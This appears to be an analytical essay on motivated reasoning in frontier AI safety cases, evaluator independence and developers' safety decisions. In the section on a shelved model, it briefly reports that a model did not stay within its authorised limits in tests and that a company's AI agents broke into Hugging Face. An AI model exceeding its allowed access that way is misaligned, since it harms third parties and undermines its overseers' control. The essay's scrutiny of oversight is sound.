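*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a safety case for the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The writer of the case splits this into two smaller claims: that the model would not make conventional attackers more dangerous, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The splitting continues until evidence, such as a test result, can support each claim directly. An argument connects the evidence to a claim, or smaller claims to a larger one, and usually depends on an assumption that the writer should state.

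In one branch of Barrett and colleagues' invented example, the claim is that staff would take the model offline within a day in a real emergency, and the evidence is a successful drill of the shutdown. The drill supports the claim only if it was realistic, and a critic could object that managers facing a large loss of revenue would hesitate. Barrett and colleagues call such an objection a defeater.

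Small doubts add up in a safety case with many parts. For the company to detect a new kind of attack and shut the model down within a week, three claims must hold. Barrett and colleagues give them illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, so if the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is 43%. On the same assumption, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each part of a seven-part fragment to be 95% confident in the whole. Even a modest bias therefore matters. If the unbiased figure for each of the seven parts is 95%, the fragment has a 70% chance of holding, but staff who put each part at 99% will arrive at 93%.

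### Starting from the answer

Barrett and colleagues call building a safety case an example of motivated reasoning, a term they use broadly for any reasoning with a motive behind it, including the wish to be accurate. They worry that a developer will be motivated to show that its model is safe rather than to find out whether it is. A one-sided document does not prove that its writers' judgement is biased, since a lawyer can argue a client's case without believing it. But people who argue for a conclusion tend to move towards believing it, as Little and Nunnari found when they assigned participants to a side.

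Motivated reasoning could affect which tests developers choose. Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks instead. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who expect a model to be harmless may choose proxy tasks that are unlikely to reveal its abilities. Even without cheating, staff might pick a very difficult puzzle, and when the model fails, the failure seems to confirm what they expected. In one of the paper's examples of good practice, a team notices that its task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

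Suppose there is an even chance that a model could do serious cyber harm, and that a harmless model always fails the test. If a dangerous model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure cuts the chance of danger from 50% to 9%. If the tasks are so badly chosen that a dangerous model would fail 80% of the time, a failure cuts it only to 44%. A reader who assumes that these badly chosen tasks were good ones will be far too reassured. Critics could make the opposite mistake by choosing tasks so easy that success is little evidence of danger.

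A developer's prior can hide how little evidence a test provides. Staff who were already 90% sure that the model was harmless would be 92% sure after it failed the badly chosen tasks. They could honestly report 92% confidence, though the test had added only two points. Barrett and colleagues therefore look at both the final probability and how much the evidence changed it.

### Challengers, recorded doubts and simulated experts

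As their main remedy, Barrett and colleagues propose dividing the work between a team that builds the strongest case it can and other people who look for flaws in it. The team starts by looking for its own mistakes, for instance by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not write the case then challenge it, followed by outsiders. After each round, the team answers the objections or records them as remaining doubts, and someone has to decide whether the company can accept the risk.

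Recording doubts makes them harder to forget, but a team could record ten weak objections, answer them all and have a case that looks well tested. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering an objection should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it to that level. The second option seems safer, since it gives the team no reason to collect weak objections.

They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. The biases cancel only if the two sides are about equally strong and well informed. An internal challenger has the same employer as the team, and an outsider usually has less time and information. A trial also has a judge who works for neither side. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), by contrast, the company's chief executive and the officer in charge of its safety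 policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

There is little evidence that challengers work. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch by accident. Someone involved thought the reviewers had succeeded partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. We can't infer from one success how often challengers miss faults or raise false alarms. Researchers could find out by planting flaws in a safety case and randomly assigning reviewers to defend it, attack it or judge it neutrally. Until then, caution is sensible, because the evidence table that Otzipka and Volbert gave to psychologists also looked like a good remedy but had no detectable effect.

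Barrett and colleagues tested the Delphi method, a form of structured expert judgement in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They used 50 copies of a small OpenAI model in place of people, and the copies played roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the copies were better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that their probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, even though the humans had more recent information.

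Even a well-calibrated forecaster may be unable to tell which events are likely. If 40 of 100 events happen, someone who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated. The model's forecasts were in fact less extreme than the human ones. When Barrett and colleagues asked it about the cyber case, it gave a 66% chance that evaluators under pressure would bias the tasks, and its answer varied little over ten runs. This consistency does not show that the answer is accurate, since repeated runs of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Human practitioners are also wary of putting numbers on safety cases. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 viewed the practice negatively and only one viewed it positively.

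### Leveson's criticism and the replies

This worry predates AI safety cases. By 2011, the engineer Nancy Leveson had argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, and she discusses their role in regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised her point as that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as their opponents. If so, outside review is not enough, because a well-organised argument for safety can lead the reviewer to the author's conclusion.

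In a related failure, staff spend so long arguing that a system is safe that they neglect to make it safe. The best-known example is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. According to MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety".

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only when a system is finished. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. But they add that the question of whether a method works and is worth the cost applies to any safety activity, and that nobody has answered it for most of them.

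On the mailing list, Peter Ladkin asked why the people who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias if it is such a big problem. In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor said he had seen no systematic bias among assessors who used safety cases, and that some companies presented the same material under both systems. Another replied that people sometimes accept a case because it is long and honest colleagues worked hard on it, which is still a bias.

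These are engineers' impressions, and a comparison of accident rates in similar industries would be better evidence. Ladkin's objection suggests that the bias may not be unique to safety cases, but it can still do harm. The alternative to safety cases is to require specific precautions and check that the company has taken them. Barrett and colleagues point out that no engineering standard yet defines how much safety work is enough for advanced AI, which makes this alternative hard to apply and leaves developers to decide for themselves.

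### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped the pledge. Anthropic explained the change by saying that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

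Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, were critical of the change at first, but in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* they largely accept this argument. They came to think that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. They also point out that the second version of the policy, from 2024, already let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections, so the company had made a similar argument well before it dropped the pledge.

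Others suspect that Anthropic gave up a promise once it became inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company's argument depends on a forecast that a pause would make the world less safe, and Anthropic admits that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. A wish to keep building could easily make that forecast more convincing. But the forecast may still be right, and the decision alone does not show whether Anthropic acted on the forecast or on convenience.

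Williams and Freund note that the old pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could have forced a pause. Dropping the pledge therefore weakened a motive for misreading the evidence as well as a promise to the public. A company could keep such a pledge and still have it applied honestly by letting an outside body decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

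Researchers could look for a pattern by listing every change across the policy's nine versions and asking people who don't know the dates whether each change loosens or tightens the policy. If Anthropic mostly loosened rules shortly before they would have applied, that would support the suspicious reading. The company could reply that people often don't discover a rule is impractical until they are about to use it. Researchers would then need to check whether Anthropic also tightened rules that turned out to be too weak.

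### "Low" risk and a disputed threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in its new model Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's staff know their models better than outsiders do, so the rating may be correct. But they also had a stake in the release, and "low" is vague. Such a rating is easier to check if the developer gives a probability and states before testing which results would raise the rating.

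METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement about the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has a further threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it reaches when AI capabilities improve at twice their earlier rate, plausibly due largely to AI research tools. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In a document for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI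 is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic already had. She works at METR but took no part in the study, and was giving her personal opinion.

METR's estimate is close to the threshold, and its range extends well above and below it, so honest readers could disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, and a motive could determine which conclusion they reach. If Anthropic declared it crossed, its July policy would require an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on such a model, and the company might have to delay development if it had a clear lead over its rivals. But news of rapid progress might also attract investors, so the direction of any bias is unclear here too.

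### OpenAI shelves a model

A company's decision seems to be better evidence of sound judgement when it costs the company money. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The simplest reading is that staff found a problem and put safety ahead of revenue.

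A company that cared only about its long-term profits might also have delayed releasing the model. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another incident could have cost OpenAI more than a delay. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime.

A company that makes a real sacrifice by withholding a model may still be biased. Suppose two companies promise to withhold any model with more than a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. One estimates the chance accurately, while wishful thinking leads the other to halve every estimate. Both will withhold a model whose true risk is 20%, because even the biased company will estimate the risk at 10%. They will act differently only when the true risk is between 5% and 10%, when the biased company will release a model it had promised to withhold.

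OpenAI's decision therefore counts against the idea that its staff can explain away any warning, but it can't show whether they have a moderate bias. The models that OpenAI released after borderline test results would be better evidence. Outside judges could read the same test records without knowing what the company decided, and say whether they would have released each model.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

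Outside assessors are the usual remedy for doubts about a developer's judgement, but the developer generally chooses them and controls what they see. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several threats to assessors' independence: reliance on one company's contracts, shares in the company, bonuses tied to its performance and the hope of a job there later. It cites the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it was auditing, and ignored signs of fraud. The experiment on forensic experts suggests that much weaker ties can also shift a judgement.

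Evaluators that refuse payment from AI companies can still have reasons to please them. METR takes no money from the companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that some METR staff also have close personal relationships with company staff. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers, so a ban on every connection might exclude the most capable reviewers.

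Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports are fairly strict as written. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have a relative, partner or housemate there. Reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the choice of reviewer. But Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

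In September, Anthropic announced that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. It chose the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies as a business partner. NPR reports that the press releases did not mention this possible conflict. Accenture may do the work well, but a firm that profits from selling a developer's products has a reason to avoid embarrassing that developer.

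Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks, while Apollo will send six people for four months, according to thezvi. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

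Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

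Employees must also feel free to talk to outside evaluators, who can hardly correct for concerns they never hear about. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, one of the two says that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

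### What evaluators may publish

An independent evaluator may not be free to publish the evidence for its conclusions. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it would have revealed commercial secrets and helped other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. METR could still say that Anthropic had made the cuts and how much they mattered.

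Apollo has a similar right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum working conditions and includes questions about conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra but that it received four. The standard let readers see how short this was, although it did not get SecureBio more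 time.

In a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September, six technology companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its new programme supports that commitment. But CNBC notes that it is still unclear who will fund evaluators, what they will be able to see and who they will report to.

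Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that evaluators will have little bargaining power until the law requires their work and defines its scope. Illinois' audit law and California's registry of auditors are attempts to establish public rules for the field. But requiring developers to hire an auditor doesn't make the auditor independent, as Enron showed, and a registry of qualified auditors doesn't by itself change who pays them. The rules would protect auditors' judgement better if they also stopped developers from choosing their own auditors.

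Koivula and Tlaie suggest a precedent from Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign qualified evaluators to them at random. Evaluators would then not depend on the company under review for a contract. Random assignment would also let researchers test whether some evaluators were consistently more lenient than others, and whether evaluators became more lenient the longer they stayed with one developer.
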